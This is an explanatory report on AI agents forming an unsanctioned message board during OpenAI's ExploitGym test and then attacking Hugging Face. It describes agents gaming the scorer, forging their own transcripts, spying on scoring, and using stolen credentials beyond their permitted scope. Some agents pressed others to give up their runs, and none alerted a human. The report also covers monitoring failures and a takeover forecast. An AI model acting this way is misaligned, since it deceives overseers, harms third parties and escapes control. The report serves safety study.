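The main evidence that Moltbook is a society is the norms Feng and colleagues described and the human-like attention patterns. The attention patterns are weak evidence, because Moltbook copied Reddit's design and a ranked feed can produce much of the same inequality whoever reads it. The low rate of returned replies and the shallow discussions fit an echo of prompts and training better than they fit a society.

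AI and technology were the most common topic in 80% of the communities that Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed, including the one named "philosophy". *AI-human hybrid conversations* similarly found that Moltbook agents turned broad subjects into discussions of AI identity or meaning. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the agents' uniform style and self-descriptions to the models, because both persisted through all the changes to Moltbook's files.

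Agents that ignore each other can still be dangerous if they all obey the same file. An intruder who rewrote that file could reach them without a cascade. Moltbook's owner could run an experiment to settle much of the argument about whether agents influence each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite work by Muchnik and colleagues (2013), who gave randomly chosen comments on a human site a single upvote and found that this made further upvotes 32% more likely. A similar test on Moltbook would show whether agents respond to each other's votes, because the posts given an extra upvote would be chosen at random.

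## The Hugging Face incident: how isolated agents became an organised group

Most agents on Moltbook ignored each other, although it gave them a place to talk. In July 2026, by contrast, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test found a way to exchange messages, even though each was meant to work alone. They divided up work and followed each other's instructions, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, reconstructed the events of 7 to 13 July from the agents' messages and logs. They give all times in UTC.

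### Isolated agents with a shared store

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives the agent a program with a known flaw, which it must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give access to the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

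On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each had its own sandbox, a simulated computer intended to keep the agent off the internet and away from the others. Their budgets differed, and many ran for days. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing without some of its usual safeguards.

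The agents had no messaging tool for these tasks, but they all installed software from the same store, a program called Artifactory that OpenAI ran on its own computers. Artifactory doesn't hide one user's activity from another. Agents that were stuck searched it for ways to cheat, and some noticed that other agents were using it at the same time. Agents could also create folders there, and any other agent could read the folder names. The Australian government's study proposes counting any channel through which one agent affects another as a link. By that definition, these agents were connected from the start.

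### The first six hours

On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible because the program discarded whatever the flaw produced. It asked for ideas by leaving a folder in the store with the request as its name. The agent later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, and the part of the store where it left its request became the main message board.

Three hours after that request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. The second three hours added only 23 agents, and messages per hour fell by about a third. In the first three hours, the number of agents had grown from one to 53, doubling about every half hour. At that pace, roughly 2,800 agents would have been posting after six hours.

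The board was probably running out of agents that could find it. Messages on it could reach only agents that were already looking through the store, and those were mostly agents with hopeless tasks. OpenAI found that the 198 unsolved tasks, 22% of the test, accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The number of agents using the board rose again when OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. More than nine in ten of these agents arrived after the first six hours, so contagion explains only part of the growth. OpenAI's launches determined how many agents could find the board, and the messages already there influenced what those agents did next. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents ever took part.

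If PHASEONE10841 had never posted its request, some other board would probably have grown, because many agents had the same problem and access to the same store. Other agents had started a separate board elsewhere in the store about five hours earlier, which PHASEONE10841 didn't know about. Agents had also left notes for each other in Artifactory in May and June. OpenAI erased those notes when it rebuilt the store on 6 July after an outage, before the leaders of its response had understood what they were.

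The growth of this board still looks like a chain reaction, since agents that found it started posting almost at once. PHASEONE10841 misread the replies as a sign that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. It is unclear why its board overtook the older one.

Newcomers needed very little explanation. The messages were terse and in capital letters, and the agent that wrote the first one said only that the flaw had "no consumer" and that it wanted ideas. A person who found that folder name would probably have ignored it, but Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand such messages immediately, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same or similar models doing similar tasks.

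### A shared cheat and a shared mistake

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested that the flags followed a formula that agents could work out from public information. According to Wijk and colleagues, less than four hours after the board started, agents had a universal cheat that gave the flag for any task. Submitting this flag would have been enough to earn an agent a perfect score.

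However, some agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, but the belief spread, and the agents spent much of the next three days trying to make a cheat look honest. They called an agent "poisoned" if the calculated flag had already appeared in its log, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their flags.

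The group could not easily correct this error. The system shut an agent down after it submitted an answer, so an agent that passed could not return to tell the others. Only agents that had not yet submitted one remained on the board.

### A coordinator that nobody appointed

About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget found the board. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes on what the agents had tried so far. The newcomer reasoned that it should find a way to delegate instead of handling everything itself, and it sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Most concerned three ways of fooling the scorer: swapping the target program for an easier one, tampering with the record of an agent's run, and interfering with the scoring itself.

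Wijk and colleagues estimate that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. The sample is small, so the true share of agents could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

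The group therefore had a coordinator that its operator had not chosen and did not know about. But the coordinator had little control over the group. Other agents sent nine in ten assignments, many agents were working on the same projects before it arrived, and it had no way to punish an agent that ignored it.

The coordinator's influence is clearest in a project that had stalled. On 9 July an agent proposed leaving behind a small program that would send information about the scorer to the board after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this, and a few of their programs reported back, but interest faded. The coordinator revived the idea, put other agents in charge of it and told them to recruit volunteers with little budget left. Many attempts failed on 10 July. Early on 11 July, with technical help from about half a dozen agents,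 one volunteer's program sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

That was a small gain, but no agent could have made it alone, because each stopped running before the scoring it wanted to observe. The volunteers also risked failing their own tasks, since a faulty program could disrupt the scoring. Some recruiters pressed reluctant agents, arguing that a poisoned agent had no score left to lose.

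### Names, mailboxes and signatures

On the first evening the agents began to name themselves, often after their tasks, and to label messages as questions, answers or requests. They started every message with the same two letters, which put the messages ahead of other entries when an agent listed the contents of the store. PHASEONE10841 may have taken the letters from a folder it happened to see there. Wijk and colleagues traced messages to their authors and found that each name usually belonged to a single agent.

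Further conventions followed over the next four days:

| Convention | First known use | Number by the end of 13 July |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to or from a named agent | 8 July | 24,778 |
| Files, each split across many entries | 9 July | 5,161 |
| Messages in mailboxes | 9 July | 19,504 |
| Automatic logs of sandbox resets | 11 July | 1,547 |
| Signed messages | 13 July | 429 |

These are counts by pattern-matching software, and the figure for replies is probably too low.

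The agents invented the mailbox twice. By the evening of 9 July, the list of messages had grown to 14 megabytes, and an agent created a folder where others could leave it replies, but none did. About five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, ran into the same problem and solved it the same way. A few minutes after that, it wanted to write to a third agent that had no mailbox, so it posted an ordinary message instead. The third agent eventually replied in the new mailbox and made one of its own. Later on 10 July, an agent inspected another agent's mailbox seven minutes after its creation, copied the idea and gave its reasons in its log. This is the earliest clear case of imitation that Wijk and colleagues found. The convention arose from a common problem and then spread by copying, much as the message board had.

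The agents also used a few words to avoid interfering with each other. An agent could call itself the "owner" of a job, or post HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to stop a plan. In one team, only one agent had the right to change a certain file in the store. The file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule, so it looked up how long a teammate had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

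Counting messages by type understates how common this kind of coordination was, though nobody has measured by how much. Of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could sort, just over half shared information or ideas, about a quarter were questions or requests, and only about one in twenty were plans, claims of ownership, holds and the like. But the software sorted each message by its opening word, so it would have counted one of the chief coordinator's assignments as information because it opened with the code for a reply.

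Anybody could post under any name, and at about 07:00 on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an unwanted action. Half an hour later an agent published a public key, a long code that lets anyone check whether a message was signed with the matching secret key. Nineteen agents published keys within two and a quarter hours.

Such a signature shows that two messages come from the same key holder, but not who that holder is. It also helps only if readers check it, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking. By then the board was much quieter, so signing had little effect on the main events. After 13 July, a later wave of agents found the board and adopted signing from the messages there.

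### Ignored holds and false theories

Nothing enforced a hold. One agent noted that it was still respecting a hold that many others were violating. Another found that someone had changed its work during its hold, so the job it had prepared would run the wrong thing. OpenAI quotes a complaint on the board that one agent's programs kept blocking a queue others needed and that the agent had ignored requests to pause.

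Vetoes failed in a different way. An agent posted a high-stakes proposal, announced that it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, and waited about 40 seconds. Nobody answered in time, so it proceeded. The agent had formally asked the group, but the others had almost no chance to read the message, let alone think about it.

The agents also passed around theories that turned out to be wrong. Early on 9 July, one agent reported that its sandbox had crashed and restarted, and asked whether others could cause such a reset deliberately. They hoped a reset would load an easier target program. One agent urged another to test a method that might permanently crash its sandbox. The second agent announced the experiment and then went silent. Within ten minutes the others had concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

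After that, agents tried to explain the spontaneous resets. They first blamed a shortage of memory, until several agents reported resets with plenty of memory free. Another agent decided from a handful of cases that the resets came at regular intervals, predicted the next wave and told a team to prepare, but the wave didn't come. Volunteers later hurried their experiments because of a forecast based on the gap between two waves, but the predicted wave didn't arrive on time. Finally one agent built an automatic log of when each reset happened, which revealed a minor detail of how resets worked.

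In this case the group corrected itself fairly quickly, because everyone could see each prediction fail within hours. The agents had no such test for their belief about the scorer, so they kept it.

### The turn to Hugging Face

The attack began as a side project. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain useful information, and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials. The next morning, the agent 38148c found working credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet, and posted them. For the rest of 10 July, some agents requested access to private datasets, with little success, while most continued with other projects.

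At about 04:40 on 11 July, agent 38148c made a Hugging Face server reveal private data. A second agent did the same and posted instructions. A third dropped its own project, raised an alert and opened a place on the board for work on Hugging Face. The share of agents on the board taking part began to climb at around 06:00 and rose from about 20% to over 90%, with hundreds more agents switching to the attack at around noon. By the afternoon, roughly 60% of all messages and files on the board were about the attack.

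The agents combined exposed credentials with previously unknown software flaws to move from Hugging Face's outer servers into its internal systems.

The jump from 20% to 90% resembles the tipping points in Granovetter's riot, where each person joins once enough others have. But the discovery also changed what an agent could gain by joining, so agents could have switched independently after reading the same post. The credentials found the day before had not caused a similar jump, although they were also on the board for everyone to use, which suggests that the content of the discovery mattered a great deal. The alert and the sight of others switching probably added to its effect, but the records don't separate these influences. An experiment could separate them by showing some agents the discovery without the others' reactions.

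Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined the attack, some only briefly. They made up at least 480 of the roughly 700 attackers, so up to about 220 attackers had arrived more recently. Agents that found the board during the attack joined very quickly, because by then it was the main activity there.

Coordination passed to other agents. At around 16:00 an agent called JAN183411 managed to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and it and another agent, LILY, began assigning others to particular "lanes" of the attack. When JAN183411 asked the group to hold while it prepared to copy a dataset, others waited for its permission to continue. The coordinator from 9 July played a smaller part. It sent agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test, and seems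 to have lost interest when they found none.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets.

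### After the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including JAN183411, stopped running at the same moment. All eleven agents that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped. They suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because they saw no agents discussing a shared deadline. It was evidently not a response to the attack, since OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July.

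Activity on the board dropped sharply, partly because so many agents had been lost and partly because the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer. This suggests that the group's size depended heavily on how many agents OpenAI was running at the time.

The damage didn't shrink in proportion. OpenAI's table of events shows that agents copied a private dataset of 731 megabytes on 12 July and Hugging Face's source code early on 13 July, well after the main coordinators had gone. The remaining agents could presumably use the credentials and instructions that the others had left on the board. Removing the board would have disrupted such a group more than removing its leaders.

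Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. One agent posted on the board that a credential no longer worked. Another mistook the error for a sign that the service was overloaded or down for maintenance, and decided to wait. Other agents returned to Artifactory and obtained administrator credentials for it that day. Over the following week, they went further into OpenAI's own systems.

### How the investigators worked

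Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts, the step-by-step logs of single agents. By the end of the first visit they had about 285, along with some 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files. They traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that these transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI checked separately and put the share at about 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied many more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300.

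To test this final set of transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and found the agent behind 99 of them. They conclude that the transcripts cover the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, although gaps in individual transcripts mean that a little over 90% of the activity is recorded. A sample of 100 can't establish much more than 95% coverage with confidence, but it makes a large hidden group of participants unlikely. The investigators believe that agents exchanged only a small minority of their messages outside the board.

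The bigger weakness is that the investigators delegated nearly all the reading of the transcripts to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, because most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens. About 5% of the attackers ran on the same model. The analysis agents produced over a thousand pages, and the three investigators could check only part of them. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

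These agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whatever agent they were reading about. For example, one attacker submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues warn that their account may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents they studied were. They found no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them but can't rule it out.

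Some of these numbers are therefore more reliable than others. Software counted the messages on the board directly, and the counts of holds, mailboxes and signatures come from patterns in the text, which anyone with the data could recheck. The figures of 700 attackers and 90% participation, the chief coordinator's share of assignments and the list of eleven leaders all depend on a model's judgement of what each agent was doing.

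The investigators also estimated when each action took place, because the transcripts recorded only approximate start and end times. They found moments when an agent happened to see the real time and estimated the other times from those. Tested on about 139,000 known times, the method was off by a median of 12 seconds and by less than five minutes in 99.8% of cases. However, the test over-represented stretches with many known times, and a few estimates elsewhere could be off by hours.

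Agents tampered with some of the evidence. They learned to make their own transcripts show a different command or result from the real one, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such changes. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they can't exclude subtler ones. The copy of the board dates from 20 July, after agents had gained control over the system that stored it. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and they think the board is largely intact.

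OpenAI set the dates and questions for the investigation, removed details that it considered commercially sensitive and let the investigators directly quote no more than thirty passages of the agents' reasoning. It didn't pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis. The investigators acknowledge that they weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators, and they stand by their conclusions.

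Hugging Face's records provide a partial outside check on the other two accounts. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's count of about 17,600 actions by the attackers. The company recovered these actions from an outside system the agents had used and matched them with its own logs. They run from 9 to 13 July, which fits the other accounts. The records confirm that the intrusion happened, but they can't show how the agents organised it.

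Nobody has rerun the same agents without the board to test how much the organisation contributed. That would be difficult now because OpenAI has deactivated the research model and locked it away. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved several things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, such as learning about the scorer from agents that had already stopped. They caution that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goal. By 13 July, after more than 70,000 messages and files, the group still had not found a general way past the check it wrongly expected.

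## The Hugging Face incident: why agents joined and why it was not stopped

OpenAI traces the incident to four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting each other's goals. Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend, such as copying an answer instead of working it out. AI systems have done this for years, usually alone and on a small scale. In July, agents did it together, and people at OpenAI who had seen parts of the problem since late May did not stop it.

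### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. If the percentage counts each task once, at most about 15 of the other 700 tasks were discussed.

An unsolved task may not be impossible. The test developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, are impossible. Unless that estimate is too high, models must have produced correct answers to some impossible tasks. Cheating could explain this, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its answer.

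An agent with an impossible task could submit a wrong answer and stop, but OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task and often turned to forbidden methods as they kept working. Most of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The subject of the test also drew agents to Artifactory, the software store they all shared, because an agent attacking a program often wants another version of it and Artifactory was the obvious place to look.

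Agents that OpenAI allowed more reasoning effort were more likely to end up on the board. This could be because they were more persistent or because they ran for longer. If each agent had a 1% chance per hour of coming across the board, about 5% would find it within five hours and about half within three days, even if all were equally persistent. OpenAI's comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

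### The check that OpenAI never ran

On the first night, the agents found a formula that would have earned them a perfect score, but they held back because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. This expectation was wrong but understandable. According to Wijk and colleagues, each agent was instructed to use only that flaw and told that it would fail if it did anything else, and the agents thought the published paper on the test confirmed this.

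The warning probably made matters worse. Agents that took it seriously went on cheating but distrusted the simple cheat, so they started more elaborate projects to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues believe that these projects made up most of the agents' activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began.

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own runs. Earlier counts came to about 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of interfering with the scorer. The agents did not try to disguise their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript would have seen that too. One possible reason is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so they may have learned that scorers ignore it.

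Agent 49903 invented the small program that agents left behind to spy on the scoring, and planned a more ambitious version for its own last minutes. It then worked out that the calculated answer was very probably correct and that its tampering was more likely to spoil the result than improve it, so it deleted the program and submitted. Its reasoning suggests that it submitted the calculated answer, in which case it passed, but it could not tell the other agents after submitting.

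### What the attackers were looking for

Most of the agents on the board already had a way to calculate the answers to the test, but early accounts of the incident assumed a simpler motive. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, for example, reported that the models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers.

To find out what the attackers wanted, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of the 100 that joined during the busiest hour, about 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, and tag every motive that appeared.

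| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts, from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

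The agents averaged between three and four motives each. For about 60%, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the motive tags in detail, and they think these two motives were often hard to separate. For example, a record of another agent's attempt might contain a solution and might also show how the scorer had judged the attempt.

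The timing of the attack left open whether agents joined because others had or because they all read about the same discovery. The table points towards the discovery, since nearly all the agents wanted something they had already been trying to get, while only a quarter had an assignment and about a fifth mentioned helping others. But the belief about the scorer had spread through the board, so the agents' common goal came partly from contact with each other. The table also covers only about a seventh of the attackers, and those that joined later, when the attack was the main activity on the board, may have had less considered reasons.

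Many agents had no clear idea how the break-in would help, but an agent with a large budget could try it anyway. JAN183411, which first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, knew that another agent had already searched one set of leaked attempts and found nothing useful. It reasoned that other records might contain something new, that it had plenty of budget left, and that it could help the wider group.

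### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's experiments required an agent to put its own task at risk. In one set, a volunteer had to crash its own target program to find out whether a modified copy would replace it. If no copy did, the volunteer could not restore the original and would almost certainly fail its task.

An agent called KAM1196A agreed to do this and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter replied that KAM1196A was already "poisoned" by the calculated answer and had no score to lose, and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A's reasoning mentions a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, then fairness, and finally a decision to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it went through with the test. Other agents urged an agent with a very large remaining budget to sacrifice its run in a different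 experiment, and it agreed after concluding that its prospects were probably near zero.

A poisoned agent could in fact have submitted the calculated answer and passed. The false belief about the scorer therefore wasted the group's effort and made agents undervalue their own runs, which made them easy to recruit.

These experiments seem to have caused some agents to stop running. On the evening of 9 July, an agent warned others to stop flooding their own systems with oversized output, because the volunteers had all gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, and no more than four stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators didn't confirm that the experiment was the cause.

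Agents also shared their discoveries freely, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents using others' work without contributing. Agents rarely made explicit trades, such as running a program for another agent in return for the same favour. One agent thought it might be unfair to keep a discovery to itself, but also noted that its task did not include any instruction for agents to help each other, so the board was risky.

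A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, and the agents may have read requests on the board as instructions rather than helped out of altruism. If so, they adopted each other's goals for much the same reason that Ash obeyed an impostor in Shapira and colleagues' trial, where it could not tell its owner's orders from a stranger's.

### Refusals, a veto and no alarm

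In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the attacking agents often wrote that they or others were doing something unintended, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. It came across the malicious datasets that other agents had uploaded, judged them to be an attack and decided to stay away. Another agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. It did neither, for ethical reasons, but it kept using stolen credentials.

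The agents had broken into a computer rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and one of them found that it could send email from there. It considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, worried that this might amount to social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and asked the board to consent or veto. In the clearest case of restraint, it dropped the plan after agent 38148c vetoed it. 38148c had itself found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and built the first malicious dataset, so it apparently saw a difference between deceiving a person and attacking a server.

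This veto worked where others failed partly because the agent that asked was unsure and waited for an answer, unlike the agent that allowed 40 seconds for a reply. Nothing enforced the veto, so an agent determined to send the email could have ignored it.

No agent told a person what was going on. A search of all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Their reasons for not doing so were that reporting wasn't part of the task, or that there was no user to tell and no obvious way to reach anyone outside. Some took their concerns to the board instead. One of them posted a call for urgent containment after it saw a private key in some logs.

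In the Google DeepMind experiment on mathematical problems, by contrast, 24% of the agents objected to the cheating, and some filed bug reports. Those agents had a channel for reports, even though nobody was reading it. OpenAI's agents had no such channel and didn't look for one, although they put effort into finding other things.

### How training rewarded the habit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score, so the model can learn to cheat as well as gain skills. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training runs and found that they had taught it to cheat.

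One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it, though it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the results. It managed to write files into the place that held the hidden copy, read the original and handed in an exact duplicate, which earned a reward. Another agent had to publish a post on a mock social network that showed a particular time. The site had no setting for this, so the agent gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time directly. Agents also got rewards in cases like this one, and OpenAI found that they probed the systems around them more and more over part of a training run.

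Cheating increased too, though the vast majority of it was much more mundane, such as finding the answer on a public website or in a project's version history. OpenAI points out that users sometimes want a shortcut, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating during training.

The agents' private messages seem to have begun by accident. An agent would write a file to shared storage as a reminder to itself or to test the system. Another would find the file, infer that other agents were using the storage, and ask for help in the same place. On 12 May an agent in training left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload a protein database file it couldn't reach. By the next day other agents were finding such notes and leaving their own. OpenAI believes the idea carried over from training with an official tool for messaging other agents, where working together helps.

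Training created a second feedback loop, slower than the one on the board. When an agent got help through an improvised channel and scored well, training made the next version of the model more likely to use such channels. In the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious messages, such as those passing on data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply.

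This may also help explain why agents understood the terse messages on the July board so quickly. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were already using Artifactory to exchange notes and reach the internet.

The evidence for the training loop comes only from OpenAI, whose terms for Wijk and colleagues excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI says only that training "likely" made the idea of a message board more evident to the agents, and it describes no comparison with a model trained without such episodes. The examples do show that agents were rewarded for breaking rules, but how much they explain of what happened in July is a matter of judgement.

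### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem before the attack, and one during the three days after Hugging Face announced it.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | One team saw an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
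| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic knocked Artifactory out, and staff found that an intruder had gained administrator rights | They rebuilt the store, closed the known holes and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual requests from accounts linked to Artifactory | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

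The alert of 27 June was the best chance to prevent the attack. Staff identified the test, the board and the route through the network eleven days before the agents started another board, which led to the attack. But when Artifactory failed a week after the alert, the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the board staff had found or understand the agents' messages. OpenAI owned every agent, but its central control was weak because the people with the authority to stop the group did not understand in time what others at the company had seen it doing.

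OpenAI also misdiagnosed the problem at first. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it writes that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models turning to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Staff therefore looked for the security hole and closed it on 5 and 6 July, but the hard tasks, the long budgets and the trained habits remained. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues studied began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and just over three hours later agents had found a way back to the public internet.

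For most of this time, nobody was reading what the agents wrote. OpenAI was already monitoring its agents' reasoning, but it had concentrated on those that write code for its staff, not those in research tests. It says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about the board, but OpenAI has since improved its searches for this kind of behaviour with the benefit of hindsight.

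The alarm on 19 July went off because agents were attacking OpenAI, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. In the hours between the alert and the first steps to stop the test, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm, and took control of a machine outside their container. In the first hours of 20 July, staff shut down 311 sections of the store that agents had used to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The same day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and told OpenAI that the address of its Artifactory store appeared in the records of the break-in.

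### An outlier or a warning

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. It also calls the incident a "warning shot" to itself and the world. Both descriptions can be true if these conditions are rare now but likely to become more common.

But the conditions were less coincidental than "confluence" suggests. OpenAI chose a test whose developers suspected that many of its tasks were impossible, trained the main model for persistence and collaboration, and gave every agent access to the same store. Similar behaviour also arose without all of these conditions. The boards of May formed around ordinary training tasks, and researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models had generally tended to create and use improvised boards since at least May.

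The habit had also spread outside the company. According to Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki*, agents that supposedly could only read the internet found a flaw in a German website in May and turned it into a bulletin board, where they discussed ways to cheat in tests. About half of them used names that suggested a link to OpenAI. At one point they were creating about 400 pages a day while the site's moderator deleted about 100 by hand. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that Anthropic and Meta have reported that their models hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI can fairly call the July attack the most severe case it has found, but these other cases make it hard to defend calling the behaviour behind it an "outlier".

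OpenAI's strongest evidence for its view comes from experiments it designed after the incident. OpenAI measured how readily models compromise systems outside the task during ExploitGym, and found that this can fall more than 100-fold when the models run with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products instead of the light prompts it uses for research. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. They probably didn't include the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI stopped all use of that model on 25 July.

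Even a real hundredfold drop would leave a risk in a large group. Suppose that 3% of 20,000 agents, or 600, would attack outside systems under the light prompts. The drop would leave about six, and the chance of having no attackers would be only about 0.25%. Six attackers can't divide up work as hundreds did, so the improvement would matter a great deal. But a board lets one agent's discovery reach every other agent that finds the board.

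Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, regards the incident as a major warning and possibly the last one this clear, a personal view that goes beyond the joint findings. The cheating that was publicly known six months earlier typically involved single agents that edited a test or opened an answer file. Cotra argues that another jump in scale, cooperation and ambition as large as the one from those cases to this incident could lead agents to set up a hidden and lasting presence inside an AI company, from which they could gain control over the development of later models. Cotra expects agents to be capable of setting up such a presence within about six months of the report.

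The comparison is sound, but the forecast extrapolates from very few data points. Wijk and colleagues also found only rare and weak signs that the July agents wanted to hide from people, though the agents often reasoned about getting past automatic checks. Cotra answers that the agents were simply trying to get past the scorer. Their methods for forging transcripts would have misled a human reader too, so a group that wanted to deceive people could reuse them.

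Others blame OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, called the incident a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure" on top of the model's misalignment. Cris Thomas of the security firm Semgrep told Infosecurity Magazine that people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and decided to keep it running. Staff did let the test continue after the June alert. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that OpenAI had switched off some guardrails and that AI systems had long cheated on tests, but argues that anyone who uses this to deny that a misaligned AI went rogue is missing the point. Human error explains how long the incident lasted, but not why agents that knew they were out of bounds carried on.

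Critics of the investigation object to how little OpenAI allowed it to cover. The terms limited it to seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May boards and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators could not ask whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry were adequate. They could not run the main model. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and further access depends on its goodwill.

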